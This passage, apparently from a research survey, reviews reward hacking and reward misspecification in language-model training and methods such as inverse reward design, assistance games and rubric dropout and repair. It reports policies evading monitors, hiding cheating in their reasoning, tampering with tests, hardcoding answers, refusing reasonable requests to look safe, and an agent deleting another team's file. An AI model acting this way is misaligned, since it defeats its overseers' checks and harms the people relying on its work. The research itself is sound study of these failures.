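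A policy can learn to get past a monitor just as it learns to exploit a reward model. In the runs that learned to cheat, the learned monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 points over training, while in the other runs it fell only slightly or rose. As a monitor, Claude Haiku was less accurate on long answers, so it missed cheating in one run where the policy's answers grew much longer than in the others. In a run that got past the probe, the later answers had more unnecessary comments, more expressions of uncertainty and more comments that misdescribed the code. The researchers think these changes may have helped the policy avoid detection, but they had too few runs to be sure.

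Some models write out their reasoning before they act, so a monitor can check the reasoning as well as the actions. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalizing reasoning about cheating did not stop most of the misbehavior, and that the models learned to hide what they were doing. OpenAI therefore recommends against strong training pressure on the reasoning, so that it remains useful for monitoring.

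### When cheating spreads to other tasks

An exploit learned in one task may affect a model's behavior elsewhere. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). According to *Steering RL Training*, they found that learning to reward hack could lead a large model to broader harmful behavior, and that penalties based on an exact monitor reduced this.

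*Inoculation prompting* also reduced it. The developer adds an instruction during training that allows or even asks for the exploit, and removes the instruction when the model is in use. The model is meant to learn to cheat when it has permission, but not as its normal behavior. The exploit may still earn reward during training, so this method tries to limit what the model learns from it.

*Steering RL Training* instead tested whether inoculation prompting would stop the model from cheating on the same kind of task once the instruction was gone. The model cheated rarely in some runs and almost all the time in others. The instruction that gave the best protection told the model its only goal was to pass the tests and then explained the loophole, but it also reduced programming ability the most. These results don't contradict Anthropic's, because *Steering RL Training* did not measure broader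 harmful behavior and Anthropic's study did not measure how much the model still cheated.

Cheating can also spread without reinforcement learning. *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that models trained on examples of fairly harmless reward hacking became more willing to exploit tasks when doing so meant causing serious harm and evading oversight. According to the study, the models may have recognised that they were being tested, which could have affected the result.

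These studies don't show that errors in a learned reward have the same effect, because the programming studies mostly used hand-written tests and the finetuning study used no reward at all. Writing a program that replaces its own tests is plainly cheating, but padding an answer to raise its reward-model score may not be, so padding might spread less.

### How often deployed models cheat

The latest independent figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety. It lists how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks when run as agents, as a share of runs averaged over 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%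 of runs. Gray Swan's press release (2026) reports that the lowest rates ranged from 0.7% to 9.5%, all for models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The release names a slightly different set of models, so the exact order of the models with the lowest rates is uncertain. Gray Swan funds these public tests itself, but it also evaluates models privately for AI companies.

The definition of cheating covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

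The rates therefore don't isolate the effect of learned rewards. They describe finished models, which may have trained on many kinds of reward. Some of the cheating probably comes from hand-written checks. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes agents that write the expected answers directly into their programs to pass automated tests, or tamper with the tests. A low rate also doesn't mean that a model's learned reward was accurate, because a model that never tampers with a scorer may still have learned to write longer, more flattering answers.

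## Writing the developer's intent into the reward

The repairs and limits described so far rely on something that can recognise a good outcome, such as an exact checker, a stronger judge or a well-behaved starting policy. But for many tasks the developer has only a rough idea of what a good outcome is, and her description may not capture even that. A reward based on that description can be wrong even if the grader makes no mistakes.

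### What she wrote, what she meant and what she would approve

Suppose a developer is training a research assistant and wants its reports to be thorough. She writes a rubric with three equally weighted criteria: the report cites at least ten sources, discusses the main objections, and describes the limits of the evidence.

She *wrote* those criteria, but she *meant* for readers to be able to trust that the report includes everything that would change its conclusion. She would *approve on reflection* whatever she would choose after reading many reports and watching people use them, which might be a short report that explains what it leaves out. The three reports in the table all discuss objections and limits.

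| Report | Score on the written criteria | What she meant? | Approved on reflection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 12 sources, ten of which repeat one small trial | 1.00 | No | No |
| B: 40 pages and 90 sources, with nothing missing | 1.00 | Yes | No, because few readers would finish it |
| C: two pages and the six sources that matter | 0.67 | Yes | Yes |

A perfect grader would give these scores, and its false-positive rate is zero when measured against the written criteria. But the developer would not, on reflection, approve of either report that got full marks, so by that standard both are false positives, and training would steer the assistant away from the report she likes best. Something similar probably happened when the policy that Mahmoud and colleagues trained met more criteria under a strong grader but wrote worse answers overall.

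What somebody would approve on reflection is also hard to specify. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, cite evidence that people's assessments of their own values can change with the order of the questions, and an experiment in which people sometimes changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument for one of the answers. A developer who wants to train on her considered judgement therefore has to decide how long to reflect and what information to use, and different choices could lead to different rewards.

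### Why behavior and preferences don't settle the question

If the developer can't write down what she wants, an agent might infer it from what she does. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the agent looks for a reward that explains a person's behavior, but usually many rewards do. Adding a constant to a reward or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change which behavior is best, so these differences don't matter. Two rewards may also agree in every situation the agent has observed and differ elsewhere. The agent can tell such rewards apart if it watches a person who always acts optimally in enough different environments.

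Armstrong and Mindermann describe a harder problem that arises because people don't act optimally. They split a person's policy $\pi$ into a reward $R$, what she values, and a *planner* $p$, which turns her values into actions, so that $p(R)=\pi$. An observer sees only $\pi$. Here are four explanations of why a researcher always stops after ten sources.

| What she values | How she acts on it |
|---|---|
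| Finding everything that matters | Gets tired and stops too soon |
| Stopping after exactly ten sources | Perfectly |
| Nothing | Does the same thing whatever she values |
| Missing what matters | Does the opposite of what would achieve it, and gets tired |

All four predict the same behavior. Any reward is compatible with any policy, because some planner always produces that policy from that reward. More observation doesn't help, since the argument already assumes the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

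Without further assumptions, an agent can't protect itself against this uncertainty. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues which implies that for any policy, there is a reward for which its regret is at least half the maximum. For example, suppose two actions are each worth between −1 and 1. An agent that always chooses the same action could have a regret of 2, the maximum. Choosing by coin toss lowers the worst case only to 1.

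Preferring the simplest explanation does not single out the first one in the table. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce the planner and the reward. Applying a planner to a reward takes only a short program, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy it produces. The second and third explanations can be built from the policy with very little extra code, so they are about as simple as possible. The fourth is about as simple as the first, since it only reverses two signs.

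The sensible explanation has to include more detail, such as how quickly the researcher tires and on which topics. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that this makes it more complex than the absurd ones. Their results also assume a "reasonable" programming language, a term nobody has defined precisely.

Preferences between answers are behavior too, and the Bradley–Terry formula assumes a particular planner: people usually choose the better answer and make random mistakes. Suppose that readers also have a bias $b$ towards longer reports, and that the long report's true lead over the short one is $\Delta r$. Then they choose the long report with probability

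$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\Delta r+b)}}$$

If evaluators choose the long report 70% of the time, then $\Delta r+b\approx0.85$. The long report might be better by 0.85 with no bias, or worse by 0.4 with a bias of 1.25. As with other systematic label errors, collecting more choices from the same evaluators wouldn't separate $\Delta r$ from $b$. The standard formula sets $b$ to zero, so it counts falling for a persuasive wrong answer as preferring wrong answers.

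Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the agent needs *normative assumptions*, assumptions about values or rationality that observation can't supply. People often agree about when somebody else is being irrational, so they must share some of these assumptions. Assuming that people mostly pursue what they value would rule out the last two explanations in the table, but not the second, because a researcher who wants exactly ten sources and stops there is pursuing what she values. It also wouldn't settle the bias towards length, because both versions of the long report's value are plausible. The developer would still have to decide which choices to trust, such as those of readers who had an hour and an expert's notes.

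### Treating the written reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) suggest that an agent treat its written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted, given the situations the designer had in mind. In their example, Alice designs a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks of lava, so her reward doesn't penalise it, and a robot that follows the reward literally may drive through it.

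Let $w^*$ be the weights of the true reward, $\tilde w$ the weights Alice wrote, and $\tilde M$ the environment in which she tested them. The features $\phi(\xi)$ of a route $\xi$ record things like how much grass it crosses. Inverse reward design assumes that Alice is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behavior in her test environment:

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M)\propto\exp\Big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\mid\xi\sim\pi(\xi\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\big]\Big)$$

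The expression in square brackets is the true reward of a route that the robot takes when it follows $\tilde w$. A larger $\beta$ means that the robot assumes Alice is better at writing rewards. Using Bayes' rule, the robot can work backwards from her weights to the weights she might have intended:

$$P(w^*\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\propto\frac{\exp(\beta\,w^{*\top}\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w^*)}\,P(w^*)$$

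Here $\tilde\phi$ is the average of the features under the written reward, and $\tilde Z$ adds up the same exponential over all the rewards Alice could have written. No route in the test environment crosses lava, so the weight on lava affects neither the exponential nor $\tilde Z$. The robot therefore learns nothing about lava from Alice's reward and stays as uncertain about it as before.

The robot then plans for the worst case among the weights it considers likely. Suppose a shortcut through lava saves 4 points, and the possible penalties for lava are 0, 2 and 7. The average penalty is 3, so a robot that maximised expected reward would take the shortcut. A cautious robot goes around, because it might lose 7 points to save 4.

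Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid world. Robots that used the method entered lava much less often than robots that took the reward literally, even when the terrain appeared only as 50 noisy measurements and the designer had no category for lava. The method also helped with a simple form of reward hacking, in which two sensors agreed during the design stage but later disagreed about lava. Robots that used it went to the target that both sensors recognised.

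It did less well when the reward depended on a classifier that sorted the terrain into dirt, grass and target. The classifier had to put lava into one of those categories, and it sometimes labeled lava as target. A success classifier could cause the same problem, because the agent can't be uncertain about a difference that the classifier has discarded.

Planning for the worst case also makes a robot avoid good surprises, such as a pot of gold. The method assumes that the true reward is close to a weighted sum of the available features, and it needs to solve a planning problem many times. It also doesn't model systematic mistakes by the designer.

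For the research assistant, the inputs would be the rubric and the questions the developer had in mind when she wrote it. If all of those questions had dozens of good sources, the ten-source criterion would be weak evidence of what she wants for a question with only three. But if she consistently mistakes a high number of sources for thoroughness, the method could confidently infer the wrong goal.

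*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the idea to several written rewards. The designer writes one reward for each environment, without having to find one that works everywhere, and the robot looks for a true reward that explains them all:

$$P(\theta\mid\tilde\theta_{1:N},\tilde M_{1:N})\propto P(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{N}P(\tilde\theta_i\mid\theta,\tilde M_i)$$

The true reward has parameters $\theta$, and $\tilde\theta_i$ is the reward that the developer wrote for environment $\tilde M_i$. The developer of the research assistant might ask for ten sources on a medical question and a search of the parish archive on a local history question, which together suggest that she doesn't care about the number ten. But the product treats her mistakes as independent. If she forgets to reward short reports every time, adding more rubrics would only make the agent surer that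 length doesn't matter.

### Agents that ask

An uncertain agent can also ask what its developer wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalised this in 2016 as a game in which a person and a robot both try to maximise the person's reward, but only the person knows that reward. Researchers now usually call this an *assistance game*. The robot learns about the reward from what the person does, and it can gain by asking.

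Suppose the research assistant could add a long appendix. If $U$ is the appendix's value to the developer, and asking her costs $c$, then asking is worthwhile when

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]-c>\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$$

If the assistant thinks the appendix has a 60% chance of being worth $U=2$ and a 40% chance of being worth $U=-3$, adding it and leaving it out are both worth 0 on average. Asking the developer is worth $0.6\times2=1.2$, minus the penalty for asking, because she will approve the appendix only if it is useful. If she answers wrongly a quarter of the time, the value before the penalty falls to 0.6.

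Overconfidence removes most of the benefit of asking. If the assistant is 99% sure $U=2$, asking gains only 0.03, so even a small penalty for asking would outweigh the gain. An assistant that is confident for a bad reason, perhaps because its developer always makes the same mistake, would go ahead without asking. Assistance games also need a model of how people's answers relate to their values, so they still face the problem Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

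Answering questions also takes people's time, and a developer can't answer one for each of the thousands of responses in a training run. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be essential for dealing with badly specified rewards, but they did not test any.

### Giving evaluators AI help

Evaluators sometimes know what they want but can't tell whether an answer provides it. In *recursive reward modelling*, which Leike and colleagues at DeepMind proposed in 2018, the developer first trains AI helpers on easier tasks that people can evaluate. People then use the helpers to evaluate a harder task, and their judgements train the next agent, which may become a helper itself. For the research assistant, one helper might check whether each cited source supports the claim attached to it, while another looks for sources the report missed.

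Suppose, using made-up numbers, that evaluators notice 40% of serious defects by themselves. A helper flags 80% of defects, and the evaluators accept 90% of its correct warnings. If the evaluators and the helper miss defects independently, together they catch 83%. But if the assistant learns to write reports whose defects the helper flags only 10% of the time, together they catch 45%.

The helper's training may have rewarded false positives too, and its mistakes carry over into the next stage. The approach also depends on evaluation being easier than doing the task. Good helpers may bring evaluators' judgements closer to what the developer would approve on reflection, but she still has to decide what to do when a reader dislikes a report that passes every check.

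### Written principles

Another approach is to write down general principles and have a language model apply them. Shan and Shao distinguish a *constitution*, which contains principles for all questions, from a rubric for a particular question. They trace the use of explicit principles to Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. In that method, a model criticises its own answers and rewrites them to follow written principles. A model also judges which of two answers follows the principles better, and those judgements help train the reward model.

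*Rule-based rewards*, which researchers at OpenAI introduced in 2024, break desired behavior into smaller statements, such as "the refusal contains a judgemental remark." A language model checks each statement, and a weighted sum of the results becomes part of the reward.

Companies now publish long documents of this kind. When OpenAI first released its Model Spec in 2024, it said the document would guide researchers and the people who provide training feedback, and that OpenAI would explore how far models could learn from the text directly. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It said it uses the document at several stages of training, and that Claude uses it to write training examples and rank possible answers.

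These statements don't show how much of a model's final reward depends on the written principles. Shan and Shao also find signs of rubric-like criteria in the technical reports for several other commercial models, including DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5, but say that developers often document such practices only partially.

Because principles are open to interpretation, a policy can follow their wording without following their meaning. Shan and Shao describe policies that pad their answers to seem complete, refuse reasonable requests to seem safe, or simply claim to have met a criterion. A research assistant could similarly learn to say it has searched exhaustively when it hasn't. According to the survey, too much training with Constitutional AI led to stock phrases and overly harsh answers.

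The survey also warns that the meaning of a criterion can change during training. It proposes measuring this as

$$\text{drift}=1-\text{corr}(s_t,s_0)$$

where $s_0$ and $s_t$ are the criterion's scores on a fixed set of answers, at the start of training and at step $t$. This would detect changes in a grader that keeps learning. But a frozen grader that gives consistent scores would show no drift on a fixed set of answers, even if the policy had learned to exploit it. Shan and Shao have not tested the measure.

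### Rubrics for individual questions

Rubrics can be more specific than general principles, but each question needs its own. Gunjal and colleagues had language models write rubrics for about 40,000 medical and science questions, usually with a reference answer from an expert or a stronger model. They instructed the models to write criteria that cover several aspects of quality, are weighted by importance, and can each be checked separately.

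In one experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions and tested it on 1,000 others from HealthBench. In every run in the table except the first, a grader gave each answer one overall score from 1 to 10.

| Training method | Score on held-out questions |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers, with no reward | 20.4% |
| Rating with no reference answer or rubric | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
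| Rating with a rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rating with a rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rating with a physician's rubric | 34.8% |

The rubrics helped, and those based on a reference answer did about as well as those written by physicians. One generic set of criteria for every question worked less well than question-specific rubrics. However, HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, which favors policies that learned to cover lists of points. In the main comparison, the rubric-trained policies scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than those trained on a simple rating, but GPT-4o-mini graded both the training answers and the HealthBench tests. Some of the gain may therefore come from false positives that the policies learned to produce. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the relative gain was up to 7%.

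Removing the *pitfall* criteria, which describe mistakes to avoid, made no difference to the score. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that useful pitfalls are hard to write in advance because the writer has to predict how the policy will fail.

Even a criterion's wording can reward the wrong behavior. In the paper's rubric for the sodium bicarbonate question, the pitfall criterion describes an answer that "does not mention the risks" of correcting the patient's acidosis too quickly. According to the paper, pitfall criteria are supposed to describe good behavior, so an answer earns credit for meeting them. If the training used this wording unchanged, an accurate grader would give credit for leaving out the warning. With the weights used in training, that credit would be 0.17 of the total reward.

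### Rewarding a random part of the rubric

When a rubric never changes, a policy can keep earning reward with the same superficial trick. For example, if "well organised" appears in thousands of rubrics, the policy can learn to begin every answer with a neat list, whatever the question. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this in *Rubric Dropout* by removing a random share of the criteria at each training step. At least three criteria always remain, and all 16 answers to a question are scored on the same ones so that their scores are comparable.

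Let $u_i$ be the weighted points by which answer $i$ beats its group's average. This lead is the sum of contributions $w_k\delta_{k,i}$, where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $\delta_{k,i}$ is the answer's lead on that criterion. If each criterion is dropped independently with probability $f$, the lead has mean and variance

$$\mathbb{E}[u_i]=(1-f)\,u_i^{\text{full}},\qquad \text{Var}[u_i]=f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_{k,i}^2$$

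On average, dropout shrinks every answer's lead by the same factor, which GRPO's normalisation largely cancels. But for the same total lead, the noise is greater when the lead comes from fewer criteria. With $f=0.5$, a 4-point lead on one criterion has a variance of 4, while a lead of 1 point on each of four criteria has a total variance of 1. Training should therefore be slower to reinforce an answer that relies on one trick. The researchers call this an intuition, not an established explanation.

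They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs about 20 times as much, score the models on separate questions with different rubrics. The table shows the average scores it gave between steps 400 and 600.

| Model and test | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
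| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medical | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medical | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The method helps mainly after a policy has started to get worse. For the 8B model on medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at about 31% with or without dropout, so stopping at the peak would have worked about as well if the developer could pay for the stronger judge. On science questions, the same model still fell 16.4 points from its peak with 50% dropout, and 21.5 points without it.

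Much of the undeserved credit also remained. At step 600, the criteria that GPT-4o-mini credited but the stronger judge rejected made up 43.4% of all science criteria without dropout and 34.7% with 50% dropout. On medical questions, 50% dropout reduced this share from 41.5% to 37.9%. Dropping 60% of the criteria lowered the medical score to 27.7%, slightly below the score without dropout, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes an answer good.

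Rubrics often contain several versions of the same requirement, so dropping one may still leave the trick rewarded. If three equivalent criteria each have a 50% chance of being dropped independently, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. *Block dropout* groups similar criteria and drops them together, so the requirement disappears about half the time. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in all six combinations of model size and subject.

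However, the researchers ran almost every setup only once. The exception was the 4B model on medical questions, where two runs of ordinary dropout scored 23.1 and 26.2, a difference larger than most of the medical gains. The 2.8-point gain for block dropout comes from this same setup, and it shrinks to about 0.9 points when both runs of each method are averaged. The science gains for the 8B model are larger and more convincing, but they also need repeated runs.

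Dropout can't reward anything that the rubric leaves out. Report A would earn full marks whichever of its criteria remained.

### Attacking the rubric before training

A developer can instead look for gaps in a rubric before training starts. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to attack a rubric and then repair it. An attacker model writes an answer meant to earn full marks despite a serious defect. The attack succeeds if the grader gives full marks and a separate judge confirms that the defect makes the answer substantially worse.

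A repair model then edits the rubric. The system accepts the edit only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model confirms that the valid criteria are intact. The process stops after seven rounds, or earlier if several rounds in a row produce no accepted change.

In one of the paper's examples, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checked only the capital's name, so the repaired version adds a criterion about the false statement. Another example's rubric asked for a definition without stating the correct one, so a wrong definition passed. For the research assistant, an attacker might write Report A, and the repair could then require ten sources with independent evidence.

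The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer was known to be better. The repaired rubrics gave the better answer the higher score in 77.1% of cases on average, compared with 70.1% for the original rubrics and 74.0% for the best competing method. The repairs mostly changed what the existing criteria required and added few new ones. On one group of tests, the average rubric grew from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria.

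Both parts of the attack mattered. The score was 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects without writing an answer, and 72.8% when it wrote answers without trying to include a defect and nobody checked for one.

The researchers also trained three small policies on 2,000 user questions with the different rubrics. The table shows their win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for answer length.

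| Policy | Before training | Original rubrics | Best competing method | Repaired rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.6% | 18.2% | 22.8% | 24.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.9% | 30.2% | 32.4% | 33.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.0% | 41.7% | 42.2% | 42.4% |

The repaired rubrics came first in 13 of 15 comparisons across these policies, but often by a small margin. The study did not track false positives during training, so the improvement is only indirect evidence of less reward hacking.

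The same language model played attacker, judge, repairer and reviewer, so it may have missed the same defects in every role. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's mistakes can end up in the repaired rubric. The judge also applies its own standard of quality instead of the developer's. It would probably reject Report A, but it might not account for her readers' preference for Report C over Report B.

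### Checklists and overall judgement

Dropout and repair both rely on a reward made of explicit criteria. The grader can instead judge the answer as a whole. Gunjal and colleagues compared the two approaches using the same rubrics. The grader either checked each criterion, with a formula adding up the weights, or read the whole rubric and gave a single rating. The single rating produced the best policies overall. The researchers found that fixed weights could be brittle but made the reward easier to interpret.

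An overall rating can take into account things that nobody listed. A good judge might give Report A a low score because its sources repeat one another, although no criterion mentions this. But if the judge gives a padded report 8 out of 10, the developer can't tell whether the extra two points came from length, tone or content. With a checklist, she can see which criterion gave the undeserved credit and change it. In the dropout experiments, the breakdown by criterion showed that 50% dropout raised the medical policy's pass rate for taking account of a patient's context from 31.3% to 44.0%, which a single rating would not have shown.

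Rubrics may also help weaker judges. Gunjal and colleagues made worse versions of answers that medical practitioners had approved. Judges of every size picked the approved answer more often with a rubric, and the smallest judges improved most. But deliberate changes create specific faults, which a rubric may catch more easily than the padding that builds up gradually during training.

A developer can train with a checklist and have a different model rate a sample of answers without seeing the checklist. If Report A gets full marks on the checklist but 3 out of 10 from the second model, the checklist is probably missing a criterion. If Report C gets 0.67 on the checklist but 9 out of 10 from the second model, the ten-source criterion is probably wrong. She should read these reports herself, because doing so may also change what she wants. But if the second model also favors long lists of sources,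 Report A could get full marks from both.
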